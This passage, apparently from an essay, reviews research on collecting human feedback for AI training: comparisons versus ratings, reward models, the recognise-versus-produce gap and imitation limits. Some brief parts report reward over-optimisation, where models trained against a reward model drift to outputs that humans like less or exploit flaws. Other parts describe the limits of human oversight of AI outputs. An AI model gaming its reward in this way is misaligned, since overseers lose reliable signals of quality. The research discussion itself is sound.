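The essay studies usually tested the two methods with different examiners or on different essays. Language model researchers have also had the same people judge the same texts both by comparing and by rating. In these tests, comparing had a smaller advantage than developers usually assume.

### Marking errors alone and side by side

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge machine translations in three ways. In the first, translators saw one translation at a time and marked each error, its type, and whether it was major or minor, and the researchers turned these marks into a score. In the second, translators did the same with two translations of the same text side by side. In the third, they saw both translations but marked no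 errors, and said only whether the two were about the same or one was better or much better. The same three translators judged each translation in all three ways.

| | Errors marked alone | Errors marked side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
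| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Shared errors marked consistently, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% | n/a |
| Shared errors marked consistently, English to German | 45% | 79% | n/a |

The agreement figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. All six figures are low, partly because the researchers chose pairs of translation systems close in quality. Song and colleagues concede that neither side-by-side method significantly increased agreement among these experts.

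The gain in consistency is much larger. When two translations contained the same error, translators who saw them separately often marked it in one and missed it in the other. Consistency also rose by about 20 points for translations that had not appeared side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that seeing pairs sharpened the translators' standards. But the translators marked errors in separate translations in 2023 and did the other two tasks in 2024, so some of the gain may come from practice.

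Marking errors side by side produced the highest agreement in both languages, even though nobody had to choose a winner. The benefit therefore seems to come from seeing a second translation. Hsee's experiment with the dictionaries is consistent with this. The second translation also helped translators notice mistakes. In a sample of 50 passages from one Chinese-to-English system, many of the accuracy errors that translators marked side by side were ones they had missed when they saw that translation alone.

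Choosing the better translation without marking errors cost about a third less than marking errors alone. Both methods ranked the two systems in the same order in nine of the ten pairs, and the tenth was too close to call. Choosing is therefore a good way to find out which system is better, though it doesn't show what is wrong with either. However, the saving is relative to marking errors, which is very laborious. Song and colleagues did not test a quick overall score for each translation, the kind of rating that did well in Walland and Benton's study of essays.

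### When one person rates and compares the same answers

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested quick scores of chatbot answers in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They took 720 conversations, each with two possible replies, from a dataset that Anthropic had released for training assistants. They had 33 computer science graduate students rate single replies from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compare the same replies in pairs, choosing the better one or neither. Two students judged each item in both ways. They then converted the ratings into choices by checking which reply had the higher score.

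| | Choices from ratings | Direct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Two students gave the same verdict | 54% | 59% |
| Two students preferred opposite replies | 14% | 19% |
| Agreement corrected for chance (weighted kappa) | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Direct choices produced more identical verdicts than ratings did, but also more contradictions, because ratings more often ended in a tie. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparing was easier than rating or gave better data. The simple model of severity predicts a result like this, because each student rated both replies to the same prompt.

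The students were also inconsistent with themselves. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time and contradicted it 12% of the time. The items that caused strong disagreement in one format overlapped by only about 25% with those in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that rating and comparing may measure different things. They may be right, but they didn't ask students to repeat either task, so we can't tell how often students would have contradicted themselves within one format.

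An earlier study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), found more disagreement. It collected human ratings from 1 to 7 and separate human comparisons for 500 pairs of answers, and the two formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs. Most of these disagreements involved ties, with one format giving a tie and the other a winner in 45% of pairs. The formats gave opposite winners in only 14% of pairs, close to the 12% that Dsouza and Kovatchev found.

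Even the remaining conflict may be mostly ordinary inconsistency. To measure agreement between people, Bansal and colleagues gave full credit for matching verdicts and half credit when only one of the two was a tie. By this measure, one person's comparisons agreed with the majority of three other people's 62.7% of the time. The same scoring can be applied to the two formats:

agreement between ratings and comparisons = 40.6% + 45.0% / 2 = 63.1%

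Changing the format altered the verdicts about as much as changing the person did. This comparison is rough, because the researchers may have combined several people's answers differently in the two calculations, but it suggests that the 60% figure overstates the effect of the format.

Bansal and colleagues also found that which training data looks better can depend on whether the final test uses ratings or comparisons. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 produce both kinds of feedback and trained a reward model on each. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from a small language model. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained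 one. That difference is too small to show that ratings are better, but comparisons no longer had an advantage. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate how much they help.

### Words, reviews and toxic comments

The strongest result in favour of comparing text comes from single words and short phrases. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) asked online workers how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were. Some workers rated each term from −4 to 4. Others used best-worst scaling, in which a person sees four terms and picks the most positive and the most negative. These two choices settle the order of every pair except the two middle terms, or five of the six possible pairs. A term's score is the percentage of times people picked it as most positive minus the percentage they picked it as most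 negative.

The researchers split the judgments randomly into two halves and correlated the resulting rankings. With the same number of judgments, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. For 83 positive phrases that contained a negation, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. Workers changed their rating in 37% of cases when they saw a term again minutes or days later.

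Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many judgments as rating to reach a correlation of 0.95. But each judgment involved four terms and two decisions, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not compare the time taken. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, cite research on another task in which best-worst scaling took about 4.5 times as long as assigning a category. If the ratio were the same here, best-worst scaling would take 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.35 times as long as rating.

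*Baby Bear* looked for a cheaper rating method. Workers judged how positive 100 Amazon reviews were, using several kinds of scale. The average of ten ratings correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' own star ratings, whether workers used a slider or a seven-point scale. The slider also gave similar results to a more elaborate version of best-worst scaling at much lower cost, so *Baby Bear* recommends it for large collections. When workers used the slider to rate replies in conversations, different people's ratings correlated at only about 0.3. People evidently agree much more about whether a review is positive than about whether a reply is good, so a method's success with sentiment is weak evidence that it will work for chatbot answers, whether it uses ratings or comparisons.

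Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, explain which disagreements a comparison can remove. In their model, a person who judges whether a comment is toxic adds up its features, each multiplied by a personal weight:

perceived toxicity = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

Suppose people judge how toxic a comment is by giving each offensive element a weight and adding up the weights. To decide whether a comment is toxic, a person checks whether the total exceeds a personal threshold. To compare two comments, the person only checks which total is higher. Suppose comment A has three swear words and comment B has one threat. Two people who both give a swear word a weight of 1 and a threat a weight of 2 will score A at 3 and B at 2. If their thresholds are 1 and 4, they disagree about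 whether A is toxic but agree that it is worse than B. A third person who instead gives a threat a weight of 5 will say B is worse, and comparing the comments does not resolve that disagreement.

In simulations, Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that comparisons usually classified comments more accurately than a majority vote, especially when people's standards varied. They turned the comparisons into scores with Elo, the chess rating system. This reduced bias compared with voting but did not eliminate it, because people can give the same feature the wrong weight, for example by treating any mention of race as a sign of toxicity. The votes were yes-or-no and discarded far more information than a graded scale would, so the result doesn't show that comparisons beat ratings.

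### Training reward models on both kinds of data

Agreement matters to developers mainly because it should lead to better reward models. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested this directly at Nvidia in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated each of two answers to a prompt for helpfulness and four other qualities on five-point scales. They then said which answer was slightly better, better or much better, or that neither was valid, but they could not call the answers equally good.

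The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Yet in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one answer, so the comparisons captured differences too small for a five-point scale. But the annotators rated each answer with the other one available, and chose between them straight afterwards, so the study can't show how well people rate answers they see alone.

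Before training, the researchers kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped pairs where even these varied widely or averaged out to no preference. Agreement between annotators (weighted kappa) rose from 0.49 to 0.88, higher than the 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings. The rise is weak evidence of how reliable people are, since deleting disagreements is bound to increase agreement.

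They then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model must score a better answer above a worse one:

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices without strength | 91.5 |
| Choices weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then choices without strength | 92.7 |
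| Ratings, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues weighted choices by strength, multiplying the usual loss, −log P, by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The loss of 0.31 in the earlier example stays the same if the annotator found the chosen summary slightly better but becomes 0.94 if they found it much better, so the model learns more from clear preferences. Another method, which required the gap between the scores to grow with the strength of the preference, did no better than ignoring strength (91.5).

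Choices that included strength of preference were therefore about as useful as ratings, and using both was slightly better than using either alone. Differences of less than a point may be due to chance. RewardBench also tests only whether a reward model correctly ranks answers to the same prompt, so it can't measure the value of any other information in the ratings.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small difference for image captions. The model's scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.887 when it learned from ratings and 0.880 when it learned from the same number of comparisons. The researchers calculated these comparisons from the ratings, so the experiment couldn't show any benefit from people comparing captions directly. In a separate test, eight people who compared captions agreed 95% of the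 time, but at least eight of the ten pairs were nearly two points or more apart on a five-point scale, so almost any method would have produced high agreement.

### When counting wins picks the worse model

HelpSteer2-Preference shows that discarding the strength of a preference can make a reward model slightly worse. The loss can be much more serious when a developer has to trade one prompt off against another. Suppose a developer must choose between two versions of a model, which researchers call policies. Policy A writes slightly better prose, but it gives dangerous answers to a few medical questions that policy B gets right:

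| | Prompts | A's advantage per prompt | A's total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 90 | +1 | +90 |
| Medical questions | 10 | −20 | −200 |
| All questions | 100 | −1.1 | −110 |

If judges always recognise the better answer, A wins 90% of the comparisons. But B is better by an average of 1.1 points per prompt.

The Bradley-Terry model might seem to solve this problem, because it infers the size of a difference from how often judges agree. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that ordinary preference data does contain some information about strength for this reason, and that a reward model's built-in assumptions can help to bring it out. Suppose judges pick the better answer 75% of the time on ordinary questions and 99% of the time on medical ones. The inferred differences are then

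ordinary questions: ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

medical questions: ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.60

The model correctly estimates that the medical differences are larger, but only by a factor of about four instead of 20. Over all the prompts, A gains 90 × 1.10 = 99 and loses 10 × 4.60 = 46, so it still scores higher overall. The model would estimate a factor of 20 only if judges picked the dangerous answer about once in 3.5 billion comparisons, and real people press the wrong button far more often than that.

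Whitfill and Slocum make the same objection with a different example. An answer that corrects an obvious spelling mistake will win almost every time, and so will one that corrects dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two corrections as equally important. In practice the model has even less information, because most datasets contain only one judgment of each pair. A reward model can still learn something from similar pairs, but that doesn't help if judges are nearly unanimous about both kinds of correction.

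Their proof that comparisons are not enough uses two developers who agree about which answer is better on every prompt, but one cares more about the medical questions and the other more about style. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method that uses only comparisons must give both the same model. If only policies A and B are available, at least one developer gets the wrong one. The proof assumes that people choose without error, which removes the clues to how strong a preference is that *ResponseRank* describes. The numerical example shows that the problem can remain even with those clues.

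Training can involve a trade-off, improving some answers while making others worse. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference optimization, the loss ended up higher on 27% of them.

### Asking how much an improvement is worth

To measure strength, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. Labellers reported that this took about 6–10% longer than simply choosing. The researchers divided each labeller's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so that people who named large sums didn't dominate, and trained the model to reduce

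(score of B − score of A − w)²

where w is the amount a labeller would pay to get answer B instead of answer A. A correction worth $5 then counts as much as five corrections worth $1 each.

The first test used pairs of very simple "models" that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which they preferred overall. Training with the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. This is the most direct evidence for the method, because labellers judged their overall preference separately.

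The results with a real language model were more modest. The model favoured the preferred answer about equally often whether it was trained with amounts (51.6%) or with choices (51.1%). With more weight on improvements that people would pay more for, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On differences of style, training with amounts did worse (55.6% against 66.7%), as we would expect if more of the training went into differences of substance. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, training with amounts gave a win rate of 5.9%, against 3.8% for training with choices, which is a large relative gain but a small absolute one.

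The experiments on bets raise doubts about prices, and these labellers also never had to spend any money. The amounts also depend on what a labeller thinks is important. A labeller who doesn't recognise a dangerous dose will offer very little to correct it, so asking about strength of preference helps only when the labeller understands what is at stake.

### Whether the answers are good, and who disagrees

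Choosing the better of two answers also doesn't show whether either is acceptable. Wang and colleagues let annotators call both answers invalid but left those verdicts out of the training data. One of their comparison-trained reward models gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, which are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The rating-trained model normally gave scores from 0 to 4, where 4 meant "perfectly helpful". A developer who wants to discard every bad answer from a dataset can set a minimum score with the rating-trained model. With the comparison-trained model, the developer can only keep the best answer to each prompt, even if all of them are bad.

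Comparisons across prompts could restore some of this information. In one task, Minni and colleagues gave people two captions for different images and asked which caption fit its own image better. Developers could similarly ask whether an answer to one question is better than an answer to another, though the comparison may be hard when the questions have little in common.

Pooling choices also hides who disagrees. Whitfill and Slocum's proof concerns a single developer's preferences, but most datasets combine many people's. Suppose 60 users each gain 1 point from policy A and 40 users each lose 3. A wins the vote by 60 to 40, although users have a net loss of 60 points. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite a 2023 paper by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, which argues that pooling preferences favours the majority and ignores minorities.

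Cleaning the data can further hide disagreement between annotators. Under their rules, Wang and colleagues would drop a pair if one annotator found the first answer much better, another found it slightly better, and two others preferred the second. This is sensible if the annotators were careless, but it removes useful evidence if they wanted different things. Developers can keep that evidence by recording who made each choice. Switching from comparisons to ratings would not help, because averaging ratings also hides disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev also describe work by Poddar and colleagues (2024), who trained reward models to infer the kind of user and improved on existing methods by 10–25%.

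## Recognising good work and producing it

The case for collecting judgments instead of demonstrations depends on people being able to recognise good work they could not produce. For example, a learner of Spanish may hear that their rolled r is wrong long before they can roll one, and a diner may know that a soup is bad without being able to cook a better one. These examples don't show how common the gap between recognising and producing good work is, or which tasks have it.

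### Estimating a duration and producing one

A simple test is to have people both judge and produce the same quality. Stevens and Greenbaum did this with short noises in *Regression effect in psychophysical judgment* (1966). Ten people heard noises of different lengths and gave each a number in proportion to how long it seemed. In the reverse task, people heard a number and pressed a key to produce a noise of matching length.

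In the first task, the longest noise lasted 23 times as long as the shortest, but it got a number only 15 times as large. In the second, the largest number was 80 times the smallest, but people made the longest noise only 40 times as long as the shortest. Stevens and Greenbaum summarised each task with the formula

number = constant × durationⁿ

where n would be 1 if the numbers rose exactly in proportion to the durations. They found an n of 0.87 when people judged and 1.20 when people produced. With a light instead of a noise, the figures were 0.93 and 1.16. In both tasks people narrowed the range of whatever they controlled, whether that was the number or the noise. The same thing happened with loudness, brightness and vibration, and the gap between the two tasks usually grew when the match was harder to make.

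Judging and producing therefore give different scales, but this is not evidence that judging is more accurate. Both tasks distorted the range, and Stevens and Greenbaum recommended averaging the results of the two. If writing works the same way, a labeller who tries to write one very formal answer and one very casual one will make them too similar, and a labeller who rates two such answers for formality will score them too close together.

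### Driving and being driven

People may also want something different from what they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a simulated route as they normally would. The students later returned as passengers and rated four styles of automated driving: a cautious style, an aggressive style, another student's and their own. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed out small wobbles so that the students wouldn't recognise their own driving.

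On average, the students preferred a more cautious driving style than their own. Depending on the traffic situation, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. A car that learned by copying these students would have driven more aggressively than many of them liked.

The evidence is weak. The simulator did not move, and the difference was clear in only two of the four situations. The statistical test also treated each student's results from the four situations as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

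The experiment also doesn't show that the students were *unable* to drive more cautiously, since Basu and colleagues had asked them to drive normally. Asking them to drive as they would like to be driven might have narrowed the gap, though people who can't recognise their own driving may not know what to change. Similarly, a labeller might write long answers out of habit but prefer to read short ones. Clearer instructions might fix that without comparisons.

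### The backflip

Christiano and colleagues had in mind simulated robots with many joints and bodies unlike ours, which people would struggle to steer. Even with better instructions, a person demonstrating a backflip would have to control the force at every joint from moment to moment, but someone comparing two attempts only needs to watch a short clip of each and know what a backflip looks like.

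DeepMind (2017) reports that a robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, or roughly an hour of work. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* says the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same backflip by hand. The function worked, but they thought the resulting flip was much less elegant.

This comparison is between judging a backflip and describing one in code. People are almost certainly better at judging a backflip than at demonstrating one, but the experiment didn't measure how much better, because nobody tried to demonstrate it.

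### Picking the best idea

Research on brainstorming provides the best evidence against the claim that recognising good work is easy. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, argued that people who list more ideas will have more good ones to choose from, but this only helps if they can tell which ideas are good.

Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, tested this with 138 students, who thought of ways to improve teaching in their psychology department and then picked the four best. Some worked in groups of three, while others worked alone and had their ideas pooled with those of two other students. A trained rater scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and feasibility. The table compares the average idea with the three favourites from each set of three students:

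| | All ideas | Favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Originality, working alone | 1.56 | 1.50 |
| Originality, working together | 1.40 | 1.55 |
| Feasibility, working alone | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Feasibility, working together | 3.94 | 3.77 |

Picking ideas at random would, on average, give ideas of average quality. The students did no better, since none of the differences between the two columns was statistically significant. Students who worked alone produced about three times as many good ideas per set (13.1 against 4.2), but their favourites were no better. The students didn't notice, and rated their satisfaction with their choices at about 7 out of 9.

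The participants may have had a different idea of "best", such as solutions to problems they had met themselves, whether or not these were original. In a later experiment with about 100 students, Rietzschel told half of them to aim for originality. The ideas this group picked had an average originality of 2.64, compared with 2.31 for all the ideas they had produced, and were no less feasible. Students who aimed for relevance did no better than chance on originality or feasibility. So people can recognise original ideas when they know originality is the criterion, although the students who aimed for it were less satisfied with their choices.

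Naming the criteria doesn't always help. In a small follow-up to the first experiment, 30 students chose from lists that other people had written. Rietzschel told some of them to look for ideas that were both original and feasible, but that group still did no better than chance. He later suggested that people see the two qualities as conflicting. Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014), in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, conclude from this line of research that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones. How people choose may matter too. The University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here’s a way to overcome this* describes experiments in which people who chose by intuition and people who deliberated both beat chance on usefulness, but only those who chose by intuition beat chance on originality.

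*Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) used a better measure of quality. In groups of four, 44 students invented products for a sports shop or a home-furnishings shop. Each group did this twice, once working together for all 30 minutes and once with its members working alone for the first 10, and then agreed on its five best ideas. At least 20 business students rated each of the 443 ideas from 1 to 10 for commercial value, and at least 44 potential customers rated how likely they were to buy each product.

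| | Average idea | Five best ideas | Ideas selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value, alone first | 4.79 | 6.03 | 4.63 |
| Commercial value, together | 4.52 | 5.18 | 4.77 |
| Likelihood of buying, alone first | 4.93 | 6.20 | 4.95 |
| Likelihood of buying, together | 4.58 | 5.30 | 4.63 |

The selected ideas were close to average and well below the five best. However, the figures for the selected ideas use more than twice as many ratings as those for the five best, so they may include ideas that did not make a group's final list.

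Girotra and colleagues also compared the students' rankings with the outside ratings. When students had worked alone first, Kendall's tau was 0.12 to 0.14, which means they put about 56% or 57% of pairs in the right order. When they had not, tau was 0.05 to 0.06, or about 53% of pairs. Guessing would get 50%. The test was hard for the groups because they ranked only their five favourites, which are probably more alike than a random five.

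The outside ratings were also human judgments, and they were consistent enough to serve as a standard. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether a few people can judge their own ideas in five minutes than about whether people can judge ideas. Labellers usually judge text that a model wrote, and a developer can average several labellers' judgments. But Rietzschel's 30 students judged other people's ideas and still did no better than chance.

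### How good a judge has to be

A simple calculation shows how much a weak judge can gain by choosing. Suppose the quality of the items follows a normal curve, and the judge's impression of each item has a correlation of r with its true quality. If the judge picks the most impressive of n items, its quality will exceed the average by

gain = r × m(n) standard deviations

where m(n) is how far the best of n random items lies above the average. It is 0.56 for two items, 1.54 for ten and 2.01 for 28, which is about how many ideas Girotra's groups produced when they worked alone first. A perfect judge of 28 ideas gains two standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.18, the highest that Girotra and colleagues found, the gain is only 0.36.

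The same formula shows when choosing beats producing. Suppose a person writes summaries that are, on average, one standard deviation better than a model's. Even if they judge perfectly, picking the better of two model summaries gains only 0.56 standard deviations over the model's average, so they would do better to write their own. Picking from ten is better than writing their own if their judgments have a correlation above 0.65 with actual quality. If the model writes as well as they do, even a mediocre judge can improve on their own work by choosing, because any correlation above zero is enough.

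### The argument from computer science

AI researchers often use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference in difficulty between producing something and checking it, and some cite this gap to explain why training on preferences works. The gap is sometimes defended as a general rule with examples from computing. Finding two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second, as Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 gives the right answer. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds sudoku puzzles and websites such as Instagram, which take engineers years to build but which a user can quickly see are working.

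The theory behind these examples concerns two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check that quickly. If the question is whether a sudoku has a solution, the certificate is the completed grid. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean their answers are easy to check but hard to find.

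Applying this theory to human judgment requires a certificate and a checker who knows the exact test. Sudoku has both, but a summary of a 300-page report usually has neither. To check whether the summary leaves out anything important, a reader must read the report, and no rule defines "important". The theory also describes how the work grows as problems get larger, not how often people get the answer right.

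John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that the argument is nearly circular. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so if P and NP differ, it follows only that checking can be easier than solving when checking is easy. His counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is easy to do, for instance with a program that prints a single word, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

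Prime numbers provide another counterexample. Multiplying two large primes easily produces a number with exactly two prime factors, but someone who sees only the product has no known way to confirm this that is much easier than factoring it. If the producer also shares the two primes, the check is quick.

This suggests a reply to Wentworth. A person who delegates a task doesn't have to accept whatever comes back. They can reject a confusing program and ask for one that obviously stops, or for a proof that it stops. Someone using a language model can ask for sources and reasoning along with the answer. But this only works if the person can follow the evidence and the evidence supports the answer.

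Another reply is that, in practice, reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, and people can tell that software is useful without being able to program. Wentworth answers that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. His critics respond that hardly anyone could write a paper without errors either. The two sides are partly discussing different claims. To choose between collecting judgments and demonstrations, a developer needs to know only which one people do better. But to rely on an answer, the developer needs to know whether people can judge it well, and they may judge it badly even if they are worse at producing one.

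In computer security, the difficulty of judging a program depends on the question. A programmer can make a program safer by keeping it simple, but someone inspecting another person's program must consider every place where a flaw could be. Confirming a flaw that somebody else has found is much easier. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike therefore suggests having a second language model point out possible bugs for a person to confirm or dismiss. A single input that crashes the program can prove that it has a flaw, but there is usually no such short proof that it has none, so a person who has confirmed and fixed ten bugs can't be sure that none remain.

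Wentworth also argues that people rarely notice when their checking has failed, so the shortage of known failures is weak evidence that checking works. His critics suggest looking at cases where the truth is established independently, as when someone proves that a program is insecure by breaking into it. The brainstorming experiments are a similar test, but they use outside ratings in place of the truth. They support Wentworth's point, because the students were satisfied with choices that were no better than chance.

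### When people judge better than they produce

The gap between recognising good work and producing it is largest when the hard part of a task is carrying it out. Steering a robot through a backflip takes skills that judging the backflip does not. Writing down a product idea, by contrast, takes a minute and no special skill. The hard part is knowing whether the idea is good, which is just as hard for someone choosing from a list.

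The quality must also be visible in the output. A clip shows everything that matters about a backflip, but Instagram users can only see that the photos load, not whether the site stores passwords safely. The quality of an early idea may not be visible to anyone yet. Berg (2019) had people rank their rough ideas before developing them, and they tended to rank the one with the most potential too low.

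Finally, the judge must know what to look for. Rietzschel's students picked more original ideas once they knew that originality was the aim. For Basu's passengers the aim was their own comfort, so they could tell which ride they preferred even when they were wrong about whose driving it was.

An answer can meet these conditions in some respects but not others. A patient who reads a chatbot's reply about a new medicine can judge whether it is clear and reassuring, even if they couldn't have written it. But they can't tell from the reply whether the dose is right. A pharmacist can write down the correct dose in a few seconds, so for the dose, a demonstration is easier to get and more reliable than the patient's choice between two replies.

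## Training on comparisons and training on demonstrations

A model trained to copy people's work is usually no better than those people, a limit called the imitation ceiling. When a developer uses many pharmacists' answers as demonstrations, the model learns to answer like those pharmacists, mistakes included. If 5% of the answers give a wrong dose, the model that fits the data best will also give a wrong dose about 5% of the time, because supervised fine-tuning treats right and wrong answers alike. Similarly, if a third of the demonstrations deserve a 4 out of 10, a third a 6 and a third an 8, a model that copies them perfectly will average 6.

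The ceiling is not strict. A developer can delete the worst demonstrations, or have the model always pick the most likely next word instead of choosing at random. Stiennon and colleagues got their best summaries with the second method. If writers make different mistakes, the most common wording will usually be sound, much as a majority vote reduces random error, but picking the most likely word doesn't help with mistakes that most writers share.

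A model can also do worse than the people it copies. During training it predicts each word from the human text before it, but in use it has to continue its own text. One mistake produces text unlike the demonstrations, which makes another mistake more likely. If a model has a 1% chance of making an irrecoverable error at each of 100 words, only about 37% of its answers will avoid such an error.

A reward model can score any text, including text better than every demonstration. Reinforcement learning can therefore push a model towards summaries that nobody has written, as long as the reward model scores them accurately. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far this works by training several models with weaker and weaker penalties for departing from the original model. Labellers liked the summaries more at first, but the summaries got worse with further training, and eventually the reward model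 gave higher scores to summaries that labellers liked less.

### Learning to play well from bad games

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained programs to play Atari games better than the demonstrations they learned from. For each of eight games, they recorded a program at 12 stages of learning to play and ranked the recordings by score. They then hid the score in the clips and trained a reward model on pairs of them to give a higher total reward to the clip from the higher-ranked recording. A new program learned to play by maximising the predicted reward. For comparison, they trained another program to imitate the recordings.

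| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Learned from rankings | Learned by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 40 | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

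Programs trained using rankings played better than the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The imitators did worse than the average demonstration in every game, so they never came near the limit of what imitation could achieve. The table therefore shows that a program can surpass its demonstrations, but not how it would compare with a good imitator.

The very high score on Q*bert was partly luck. The reward model was poor at predicting scores in that game, but the program happened to find a way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that no demonstration contained. The reward model was also poor on Hero, where the program scored nothing.

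These rankings came from the true scores. When workers on Mechanical Turk compared the recordings instead, the majority chose correctly for only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. The resulting programs still beat the demonstrations in five of the eight games. When the method used recordings of human beginners, ranked by true score, it beat the best human game in three of five cases.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, worked out when a program is certain to beat its demonstrator:

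best possible score − demonstrator's score > policy error + 2 × reward error / (1 − γ)

The scores are total rewards, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the one before. The reward error is the reward model's largest mistake at any step, and the policy error measures how far the program's behaviour is from the best possible. If γ is 0.99 and the reward error is 0.01, the last term is 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. Even with no policy error, the demonstrator must then fall more than 2 points short of the best possible score.

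A program may beat its demonstrator without meeting this condition, but the formula shows why the demonstrator's skill matters. A rough reward model may be good enough when the demonstrators are mediocre, because they leave plenty of room for improvement, but improving on experts requires a very accurate one.

### Early results with language models

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to compare models' summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on comparisons, won 61% of the time, while a model ten times as large, trained only on demonstrations, won 43%. A comparison-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70%. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries a perfect 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the human summaries and 20% of those from a demonstration-trained model of the same size.

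Some of this advantage came from the comparison-trained models writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length reduced the larger model's win rate to about 65% and removed about a third of the gap between that model and the demonstration-trained model of the same size.

The human summaries were also easy to beat, so a model that beat them had not beaten the best that people can write. Reddit users wrote theirs for other readers, not as examples for a model. The human summaries of news articles were no better as examples. Labellers rated them 5.5 out of 7 on average, but rated the first three sentences of the article 6.2. The researchers checked 20 of the cases where labellers most strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13, the human summary left out a key point, often because its author expected readers to have seen the headline, and in 10 it added information that was not in the article.

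In a more relevant comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers about 73% of the time over those of an equally large model trained only on demonstrations. Labellers who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences. The paper's best-known result is that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model over 100 times larger, but this provides little evidence about demonstrations because that GPT-3 model was not trained on them.

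Researchers at Meta described a similar experience in *Llama 2* (2023). Demonstrations from different suppliers produced models of very different quality, as we would expect if a model learns to write about as well as the people who wrote its demonstrations. After collecting 27,540 demonstrations, the researchers compared 180 of them with the model's answers and found that the model often did about as well as the annotators. They therefore stopped collecting demonstrations and put more effort into comparisons, eventually gathering 1.4 million, or about 51 for each demonstration.

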